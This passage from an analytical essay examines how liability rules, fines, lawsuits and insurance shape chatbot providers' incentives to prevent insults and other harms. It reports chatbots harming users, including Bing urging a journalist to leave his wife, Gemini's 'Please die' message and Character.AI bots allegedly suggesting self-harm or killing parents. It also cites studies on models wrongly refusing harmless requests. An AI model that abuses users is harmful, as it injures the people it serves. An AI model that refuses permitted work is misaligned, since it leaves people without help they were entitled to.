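Fault liability gives the provider a slightly stronger incentive to install the filter than strict liability does, because a provider with the filter counts as careful and owes nothing for the insults that still get through. The filter pays for itself if about 55% of victims claim, compared with 61% under strict liability. The 55% figure assumes that every claimant can prove fault. If only half can, the saving falls to 18,250 yuan.

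Fixed damages help victims who can't prove their loss, but their effect on safety spending depends on the amount. California's minimum of US$1,000 per violation does not apply to insults, but if it did, the filter would pay for itself once about 9% of victims claimed. At 500 yuan, the lowest amount suggested for China's personal information law, the filter would not pay for itself even if every victim claimed.

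A **fine** doesn't depend on how many victims claim, which is its main advantage for small harms. Under China's Consumer Rights Protection Law, the maximum is 500,000 yuan when a business has gained nothing, so the filter would have to prevent four such fines a year to be worth buying. It couldn't guarantee that, since a regulator might act on one of the 365 remaining insults. The threat of a suspension order, or of a British fine based on worldwide turnover, would give the provider a much stronger reason to buy the filter.

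Group actions solve under-claiming most directly, because one lawsuit can cover people who would never sue alone. The filter would pay for itself if the yearly chance of a fully successful action were above 61%. American providers can often avoid such lawsuits through arbitration clauses.

### What the notice rule rewards

A provider that acts promptly on a complaint avoids liability under China's notice rule for what happened before. The rule therefore gives providers a financial reason to spend on a fast complaints team, but not on preventing the first insult.

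Suppose a new version of the model insults ten users a day, the first complaint arrives after ten days, and the provider needs another 20 days to correct the fault. By then the model has insulted 300 people. Cutting the correction time to two days would reduce the number to 120. Better testing before release might have prevented all of the insults, but the notice rule gives the provider no reason to pay for it. The rule puts fast correction ahead of prevention, which is the wrong priority because correcting the model later doesn't undo an insult.

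The rule can also make a provider reluctant to hear complaints. China's 2023 Interim Measures limit this problem by requiring a convenient complaints procedure. Jiang reports that the drafters of the 2026 Supreme Court Opinions recognised that victims lack complaint channels and face high legal costs. Article 8 therefore explains how courts should apply orders against personality rights infringements in AI cases, so that victims don't have to rely on a slow lawsuit afterwards.

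A court could restore some of the incentive to test by treating inadequate testing as fault under Article 3. If it considered only what the provider knew, a company could lower its risk of liability by not looking at its own logs.

### When two companies could prevent the insult

A developer can train a model to be polite, and a provider that licenses it can add a filter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's analysis to this kind of supply chain. If several companies can reduce a harm, any company the liability rule leaves out will tend to spend too little on prevention.

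Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies the problem with a mathematical model of everyday failures such as toxic replies. A developer first chooses how much safety training to give its AI. Competing companies then negotiate a fee to use the AI, add their own safety training, and decide how much to produce. Only these competing companies bear the cost of accidents. The accident rate falls as a power of the amount of training data, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

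Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the companies using the model to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer product also takes business from competitors. The developer may spend too little, because its training benefits every company that uses the model and it isn't fully paid for this through fees. Making the developer liable for accidents produces a similar result in Tsoy's analysis, presumably because the companies can shift the cost through the fee they negotiate.

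In the model, a minimum safety standard increases safety spending whether it applies to the developer or to the companies it supplies. A strict standard also reduces profits, and may slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. These results come from equations, not observations of companies. The model also assumes that more safety training never makes the chatbot less useful, although badly designed safety measures can do so in practice.

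### The cost of too much caution

A user whom a chatbot insults may have a legal claim, but a user whom it wrongly refuses to help usually has none, so liability can make a provider too cautious. Shavell shows that a company may also spend more than the socially optimal amount on safety if courts sometimes mistake careful companies for careless ones.

The illustrative filter looked worthwhile because we assumed it never blocked anything harmless. Suppose instead that it interrupts one harmless conversation in 10,000. That makes 3.65 million needless interruptions a year, or more than 1,100 for every insult it stops. If each interruption costs the user one yuan in wasted time, the filter does more harm than good. With that cost, it is worth running only if it interrupts fewer than about one harmless conversation in 28,000.

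Filters are especially likely to block harmless replies to requests for mockery, dark fiction or blunt criticism, because those replies can contain the same words as real abuse. In test case C, a filter that blocked every joke about disability would have spared the user, but it would also stop the chatbot from helping a disabled comedian write jokes about his own life.

*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models respond to requests for jokes when the joke's speaker and target are swapped and the rest of the request stays the same. One model's refusal rate differed by 67.5 percentage points between jokes in which a wealthy person mocked a poor one and the reverse. Four of the five models refused jokes by able-bodied people about physically disabled people 47.5 to 63.8 percentage points more often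 than the reverse.

Some of that difference is defensible, since context affects how cruel a joke is. But the models were also more permissive when the speaker was blind than when the request didn't identify the speaker, so their responses depended partly on who was supposed to be joking. Kim and colleagues did not test people who ask for jokes about themselves, as in test case C.

Models sometimes refuse to make abusive text more polite. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) measured how nine models responded when asked to rewrite hateful or abusive English text in acceptable language. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and the collection of texts. A chatbot could therefore refuse to help someone soften an angry message because the message is angry.

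More refusals do not necessarily make a model safer. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models. Refusal rates on harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones ranged from 0.26% to 40.70% and had almost no correlation with how often the models complied with harmful requests (−0.03). The model that refused most still complied with 11.70% of harmful requests. One version of Alibaba's Qwen refused only 0.80% of the harmless requests and complied with 0.16% of the harmful ones. A court should therefore not accept a high refusal rate as evidence of care. The study also found weaker protection against attacks on disabled people than against attacks on prominent racial and religious groups, which is relevant to test case C.

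Many of those models are small or old, and the best current ones refuse much less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports how often the model refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages. It refused 0% of them through the programming interface and 0.34% in the consumer app, where Claude Sonnet 5 refused 1.54%. The app gives the model additional safety instructions, which raised the share of harmful requests it handled safely from 94.67% to 99.53%, with only a small increase in refusals of harmless ones. The tests did not include the separate filters Anthropic uses for subjects such as cybersecurity, which it says still block some harmless uses.

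Competition gives providers a reason to reduce unnecessary refusals. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of models on biology questions, notes that leading companies now advertise lower false-refusal rates, although no shared evidence supports these claims for scientific work. This pressure is weaker where companies fear a few very expensive lawsuits. A provider worried about lawsuits over suicide might make its chatbot avoid all emotional conversation while doing little about ordinary rudeness.

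A provider might also withdraw a useful service, as several Chinese companies did with their chatbot agents. Suppose a free companion feature earns its provider 1 million yuan, creates 1.5 million yuan of expected liability, and is worth 10 million yuan to its users. The provider will close it even though the benefits far exceed the harm. Charging users could save the feature, but some who benefit most may be unable to pay.

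### Should providers face more liability?

*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) favours strict liability because it makes a company bear the full cost of the harm it causes. Under strict liability, regulators don't have to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is, and the company can use its own expertise to choose precautions. Weil thinks fault liability is too narrow. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a heavy car. Weil expects courts to ask whether an AI company used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the system at all.

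This argument is stronger for the woman in test case B than for the man in test case A, because the decision to sell companionship to lonely people may matter more than any particular filter. However, American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that courts should drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon, which popular chatbots could hardly meet. Even without that requirement, an office assistant that is occasionally rude would still be hard to classify as dangerous.

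Weil also accepts that market pressure gives users some protection, since they can move to a competitor. He is more concerned about people who have no dealings with the company, so a Rhode Island bill he helped design would cover injuries to non-users. The bill would presume that the AI had whatever state of mind a judge or jury would infer in a person who behaved the same way. That presumption would remove the problem of intent in many insult claims, but not for users insulted in private. It might help the customers who received the obscene card in test case D.

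Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argues in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that it is too early to rely heavily on liability because the technology and the norms around it are still developing. He adds that judges may lack the expertise to set good standards, and that differing state laws would burden small companies most. He also says companies might respond with "accountability theatre", producing paperwork instead of making their products safer.

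His point about norms is weak for insults, because people already agree that an assistant should not call a polite user an idiot. His concern about expertise is more serious, since the Hand formula requires a court to estimate how well a filter works and how often it blocks harmless replies. Weil answers that strict liability avoids conflicting compliance rules, because a company pays for whatever harm it causes. But the court would still have to decide which harms the company must pay for, and states disagree about compensation for distress.

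The Hand formula gives small companies some protection. If a chatbot has a tenth of the conversations in the example, the same filter prevents only 328,500 yuan of harm, so a small provider would not be negligent for refusing to spend 2 million yuan on it. That protection disappears if providers can rent filters cheaply by the conversation, or if a court simply compares a small company with OpenAI.

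China's Supreme People's Court made fault the general rule partly to protect a young industry. According to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, the court said excessive liability at an early stage could discourage innovation. That concern is reasonable for large, unpredictable claims, but compensation for ordinary insults would hardly threaten the industry. Jiang puts China's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, and paying for every insult in the illustrative example would cost about three millionths of that, before legal fees. The court's adjudication committee also wanted judges to restrain companies' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety.

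Weil thinks the fear that liability will discourage innovation is overstated, because a technology as valuable as AI will still attract investment if companies pay for the harm it does. He compares this to making polluters pay, a comparison that works best when a company also collects most of the benefits through its prices. The provider of a free chatbot doesn't, so making it pay for all the harm could cause it to withdraw a service that people would miss.

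One could instead limit strict liability to serious harm. The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, sets out an argument for confining negligent-design claims to injuries to people and property. The law doesn't exempt makers of driverless cars to promote innovation, but physical injury is more serious than damage to reputation, and claims over words can discourage lawful speech. The argument is even stronger for a private insult that damages nobody's reputation, but much weaker if the abuse causes a diagnosed illness.

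A small incident can reveal a much larger danger. LawAI, a legal research institute, has published a proposal to impose punitive damages for modest harm when the incident could easily have become a catastrophe too large for the company to pay for. A more limited version of the idea might cover Gemini's "Please die" message to a student, since the message could have reached someone already considering suicide. But a company like Google can pay compensation for a death, so the proposal's main reason for punishing near misses doesn't apply. A regulator could investigate such a message without waiting for an injury or giving the recipient a windfall.

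## What have companies done after complaints, lawsuits and fines?

Companies have little financial reason to prevent ordinary rudeness, because so few insulted users bring legal claims. Several have still restricted or corrected an abusive chatbot within days, without waiting for a court. Larger changes, such as shutting minors out of a companion app, came after families sued over deaths and self-harm. It is hard to say how much those lawsuits contributed to these changes, because press coverage, official inquiries and financial trouble came at the same time and there are few companies to compare.

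### Corrections without a lawsuit

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users. The chatbot argued with some of them, told one they had not been a good user, and urged a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns and users to 50 turns a day, explaining that very long conversations could confuse the model. It then raised the conversation limit in steps, reaching 30 turns by June.

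Publicity and commercial interests explain Microsoft's limit on conversation length better than law does. Nobody had won a judgment against Microsoft over the chatbot's insults, but the company was trying to win searches from Google while newspapers printed the chatbot's worst replies. The limit also disrupted little use, since Microsoft said that most people found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations went past 50 messages. A companion app could not adopt such a limit as easily because it sells long conversations.

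Tencent also acted without a judgment or any known penalty. It promised improvements after Yuanbao's first outburst and, TechNode reported, a correction after the second. Bad publicity was enough to get these promises and an apology. The January correction may have reduced the insults even though they recurred within two months. For example, if a chatbot insults ten users a day, a correction that removes 90% of the insults still leaves one a day. Tencent published no test results, so outsiders can't tell whether its correction had any effect.

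Official orders and fines have mostly concerned problems other than chatbots insulting their users. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop using Italians' data, partly because of the risk to children. The company also ended sexual role play that month, perhaps partly because of the order. In March it restored the feature for existing customers, many of whom had protested, plainly for commercial reasons. The authority fined the company €5 million in 2025 and still found faults in its age checks. Neither the order nor the fine was about Replika's verbal abuse of users.

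### Character.AI's safeguards

Character.AI changed its app repeatedly while families were suing it. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, eight months after her son's death. That same day, the company announced changes to keep minors out of sexual conversations, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* describes the company's post offering condolences, which linked to the announcement, and a new feature that responds to words connected with suicide. Such features take more than a day to build, so some of the work must have begun before Garcia sued. The lawsuit probably affected when the company announced the features more than whether it built them.

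Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024, alleging that a chatbot had told a young user to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Within days the company announced parental controls and a separate model for teenagers that was supposed to avoid romantic conversation. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* adds that it was removing some imitations of copyrighted characters, so the threat of lawsuits from media companies was affecting the app too.

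If Kentucky's allegations are right, these safeguards left serious gaps, because the conversations in its complaint took place in 2025. Oberoi reports that the chatbot that allegedly called a user "a whale" also gave the advice "starve yourself for a week or two". The user who emailed the help centre in March 2025 reported being told to jump off a bridge. Safeguards that respond when users mention suicide can miss cases where the chatbot brings it up first.

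On 29 October 2025 the company went much further, announcing that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day, and it introduced a new system for checking ages. Nolan reports that the company gave regulators' inquiries as one reason. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) mentions pressure from lawmakers as well as the lawsuits.

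At the time of the announcement, the Federal Trade Commission was questioning seven companies about how their chatbots affected children. California's governor had signed SB 243 two weeks earlier, and two US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before. Any of this pressure could have prompted the decision. Commercial motives alone are a less likely explanation because the app was popular with teenagers, though they may have brought in little subscription revenue.

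The ban did not change the app for adults, such as the woman in test case B. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, told *Fortune* that it left in place design features that make users, including those over 18, emotionally dependent.

Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that Garcia's settlement in January 2026 also included Character.AI's two founders. That settlement and the related ones covered lawsuits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). The parties did not publish the terms, so other providers learned less than they would have from a judgment. They know that such cases can end in a settlement, but not how much one costs or which precautions would have protected them.

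### Did lawsuits bankrupt Character.AI?

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, under a procedure that let it keep operating while it looked for a buyer. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company cited its high costs first, then possible liabilities from litigation and its dealings with regulators.

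Character.AI's figures suggest that the costs mattered more. Bot Mutiny, relying on 404 Media's report of the chief executive's declaration, says that the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. Its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. From January to August 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on salaries and benefits, or about $9.5 million a month. Even with record revenue in each of those months and no legal fees, it would have lost more than $4 million a month.

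Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company said its business was unsustainable even without its legal problems, although enormous legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy. This accounting leaves out the lawsuits' indirect effects. They may have frightened off investors who could have covered the losses for longer. Turning away minors may have reduced advertising revenue, though it also saved computing costs. Many employees left because they doubted that the company would survive, and the lawsuits probably added to their doubts. The lawsuits may have brought the bankruptcy forward, but they don't explain why the company was losing so much money.

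To save money, the company cut staff, rented cheaper computing and adapted open models instead of developing its own large ones. These changes could have improved or reduced safety, because an open model may be safer than the one it replaces, but staff cuts leave fewer people to test it and answer complaints.

The bankruptcy also shows a limit to what damages can achieve. Character.AI listed assets of between $50 million and $100 million, and liabilities in the same range, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*. A company can't lose more than its assets, so one with $50 million would lose no more from a $500 million judgment than from a $50 million one. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof. The problem is worst for small companies with risky products, including the makers of several companion apps.

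On 2 December Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the app at auction with a bid worth over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of the company's intellectual property (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The cash part of the winning bid was $24.7 million and the sale covered 21 million accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. The company planned to complete both sales around the end of December if the bankruptcy court approved them.

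A buyer in this kind of sale usually takes the assets free of earlier claims. A user whom the app made ill in 2025 would have to compete with other creditors for the money from the sale. The new owner would answer only for what the app does from now on. Adult users' chat histories go to the new owner, so that evidence should survive, but the accounts of users under 18 don't transfer. Families who may want to sue should make sure somebody preserves those records.

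The bankruptcy sale gave regulators some influence without having to win a lawsuit. In October, dozens of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy, and they reserved the right to object. A buyer who wants a quick sale has a reason to accept such conditions, even if no court has found that the app harmed anyone.

### OpenAI's age checks

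OpenAI responded to its first widely reported lawsuit over a suicide much as Character.AI had. It published an account of its safeguards and planned improvements on the day Adam Raine's parents sued, in August 2025, and introduced parental controls about a month later. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from how they used ChatGPT, so it could give likely minors a more restricted version.

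A company may introduce age checks both to reduce its liability and to sell a less restricted product to adults. In October 2025, OpenAI said it planned to allow erotic content for adults, which it could hardly do without distinguishing them from children.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed in October, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). The main protections came before the states' lawsuits, so they can't be a response to them. The Raines' lawsuit, the publicity it attracted and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry, which began two weeks after that lawsuit, are more plausible causes.

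Both companies concentrated on suicide, self-harm and sexual conversations with minors, the harms that families had sued over. That was sensible, because those harms are much worse than rudeness. But there is no sign that the lawsuits made either company work harder to stop its chatbot from belittling adults. Lawsuits over an insult alone are almost unknown, so companies have had no comparable reason to publicize efforts to prevent insults.

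### What happens when insurers exclude AI?

Many businesses carry general liability insurance, which covers injuries and property damage they cause, usually covers claims such as libel, and normally pays for their lawyers. Until recently, most policies did not mention AI, so insurers might have to pay for harm they had not considered when setting premiums. The law firm Fenwick says insurers are now specifying what they will cover, sometimes expressly including AI but more often excluding it.

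In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. By July, insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use three of them, a lawyer told Insurance Journal (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). According to the website Agent Liability EU, one version removes cover for injury, property damage and claims such as libel, while a narrower one removes cover only for claims such as libel. Under the narrower version, a policy might still pay for the depression in test case B, if the state's law treats it as bodily injury, but not for a defamation claim over the New Year card in test case D.

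Jones Day (2026), another law firm, points out that other policies may still pay, including those covering cyber incidents and errors in technology services. A large provider can also pay most claims itself. The exclusions matter more to a small company that puts a licensed chatbot on its website, because it may have no indemnity from the developer and now perhaps no insurer to pay for its defence.

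This could improve safety or make it worse. Insurance gives companies less reason to take care if the insurer charges careful and careless companies the same premium. In the earlier illustration, the filter paid for itself once about 61% of victims claimed damages equal to their harm. If an insurer paid 80% of every claim and charged the same premium with or without the filter, the company would bear only a fifth of the cost. Even if every victim claimed, the filter would then pay for itself only if courts awarded about three times the harm. An exclusion avoids this problem because the company bears the whole cost of claims.

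An insurer that covers chatbots can make companies safer by demanding test results, charging less for good filters and refusing to cover a roast feature without limits on its subjects. Insurers have a reason to learn which precautions work only if they pay when those precautions fail. Excluding AI from cover gives a company with few assets little extra incentive to be careful, because bankruptcy limits what it can lose, and it leaves the company's victims without a defendant able to pay. For companion apps, cover that depends on reasonable precautions would probably do more good than an exclusion. Insurers' AI exclusions are less than a year old, so it is too early to know how companies will respond.

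### How liability changed research in manufacturing

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, used insurance premiums to measure what product liability cost large American manufacturers in the 1980s, and compared this with the companies' R&D intensity, the share of sales they spent on research and development. At the average level of liability costs, R&D intensity was 15% higher than it would have been without those costs, so a company that would otherwise spend 4% of its sales on research would spend 4.6%. The effect was positive at low and moderate costs but negative at very high ones. It was also stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were redesigning products to make them safer.

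Viscusi and Moore compared different companies in the same period, so they couldn't fully separate cause and effect. Companies that invent more may also face more lawsuits, because new products carry unfamiliar risks. R&D spending also includes work unrelated to safety. An AI company could increase its research budget by 15% and spend the entire increase on making its model better at mathematics.

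The result still suggests that the same legal system could affect two kinds of chatbot harm differently. Companies face almost no liability for a rude reply, so they have little legal reason to prevent one. Liability for a suicide might be high enough to make a small company abandon companion chatbots instead of improving them.

### When DuPont's customers went bankrupt

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, found a much more harmful effect among makers of medical implants. In the 1980s Vitek made jaw implants from a polymer supplied by DuPont. The implants failed, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had plenty of money but had not designed the implants. After similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants, suppliers of polymers and silicone withdrew from the implant market generally.

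Galasso and Luo used all American medical device patents applied for between 1985 and 1995 and later granted. They identified implants from the text of the patents and left out jaw and breast implants, since the failures of those products could have reduced research on them directly. They then compared the change in implant patents (*I*) with the change in other device patents (*C*), using a method called difference-in-differences:

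(*I*ₐfter − *I*before) − (*C*after − *C*before).

The second bracket removes trends that affected all medical devices. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. Foreign companies had better access to foreign suppliers and were less affected, which supports the explanation that American companies couldn't get materials. DuPont's own polymer research did not measurably decline. In 1998, Congress protected the suppliers from most such claims, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

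Galasso and Luo say the same thing could happen in AI, because harms are hard to predict and many of the companies that build on a supplier's product are small. A developer that licenses its model resembles DuPont, and the maker of a companion app resembles Vitek. The developer may stop licensing its model to companion apps if claimants sue it whenever an app's maker goes bankrupt. Google's position in Garcia's case was somewhat similar, although she alleged that Google was much more closely involved than DuPont was with Vitek.

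The comparison has two weaknesses. First, many companies can run open models on their own computers, and a developer can't take back those copies, whereas DuPont could stop deliveries. Second, implants were a tiny part of DuPont's business, so it gave up little by leaving that market. A developer that earns much of its money from consumer chatbots would give up much more, though it could still refuse to supply the riskiest apps.

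### Do lawsuits make products safer?

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) studies 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020, where the companies being sued had made the products themselves. Large groups of lawsuits over a type of device lasted about seven years on average. During that time, the companies being sued were about 40% less likely to seek approval for a new device of that type, and competitors selling the same type slowed down about half as much. The companies did not slow down in other product areas or file fewer patents, and new products returned to their earlier rate around the second year after the lawsuits ended.

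The devices that did reach the market appeared safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported with devices introduced during or after the lawsuits. Galasso and Luo didn't know how often doctors used each device, so they couldn't calculate the risk to patients. To partly make up for this, they examined patents and found more work on safety.

They suggest that companies delay redesigning a product because claimants may use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. Chatbot providers have behaved differently so far. Character.AI and OpenAI each announced changes on the day a family sued, and Microsoft restricted Bing within two weeks of its launch. Changing a chatbot's filter doesn't require official approval or a new factory, and leaving a known danger in place could look worse in court than correcting it. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide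 to how quickly a provider would correct abusive replies, though it may be more useful for predicting whether a company facing lawsuits would launch another companion chatbot.

Another of their findings applies more easily to chatbots. For about 20 years, the US Food and Drug Administration let some manufacturers report problems to a database that the public couldn't see, which received 5.8 million reports. Public reports made lawsuits more likely, but the hidden ones did not. Chatbot providers likewise keep conversation records private, so their risk of a lawsuit depends mainly on what users publish or tell a lawyer. Tencent answered Jianghan after he posted screenshots and a recording. A user who tells nobody what her companion chatbot says to her puts almost no pressure on its provider, even if the provider's logs show exactly what happened.

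To measure directly how liability affects chatbots, researchers would need a law that applies to some providers but not others. They could then run the same tests for abusive replies before and after it took effect. California's SB 243 is not ideal, because a provider may give users in every state the same model. China's 2026 Companion Measures offer a clearer comparison between companion apps and ordinary assistants, but several companies closed their chatbot agents when the rules arrived. Testing only the remaining apps could make the rules look more effective than they were, because the worst products might have closed rather than improved. Researchers would also have to count the closures and ask users what they had lost as a result.
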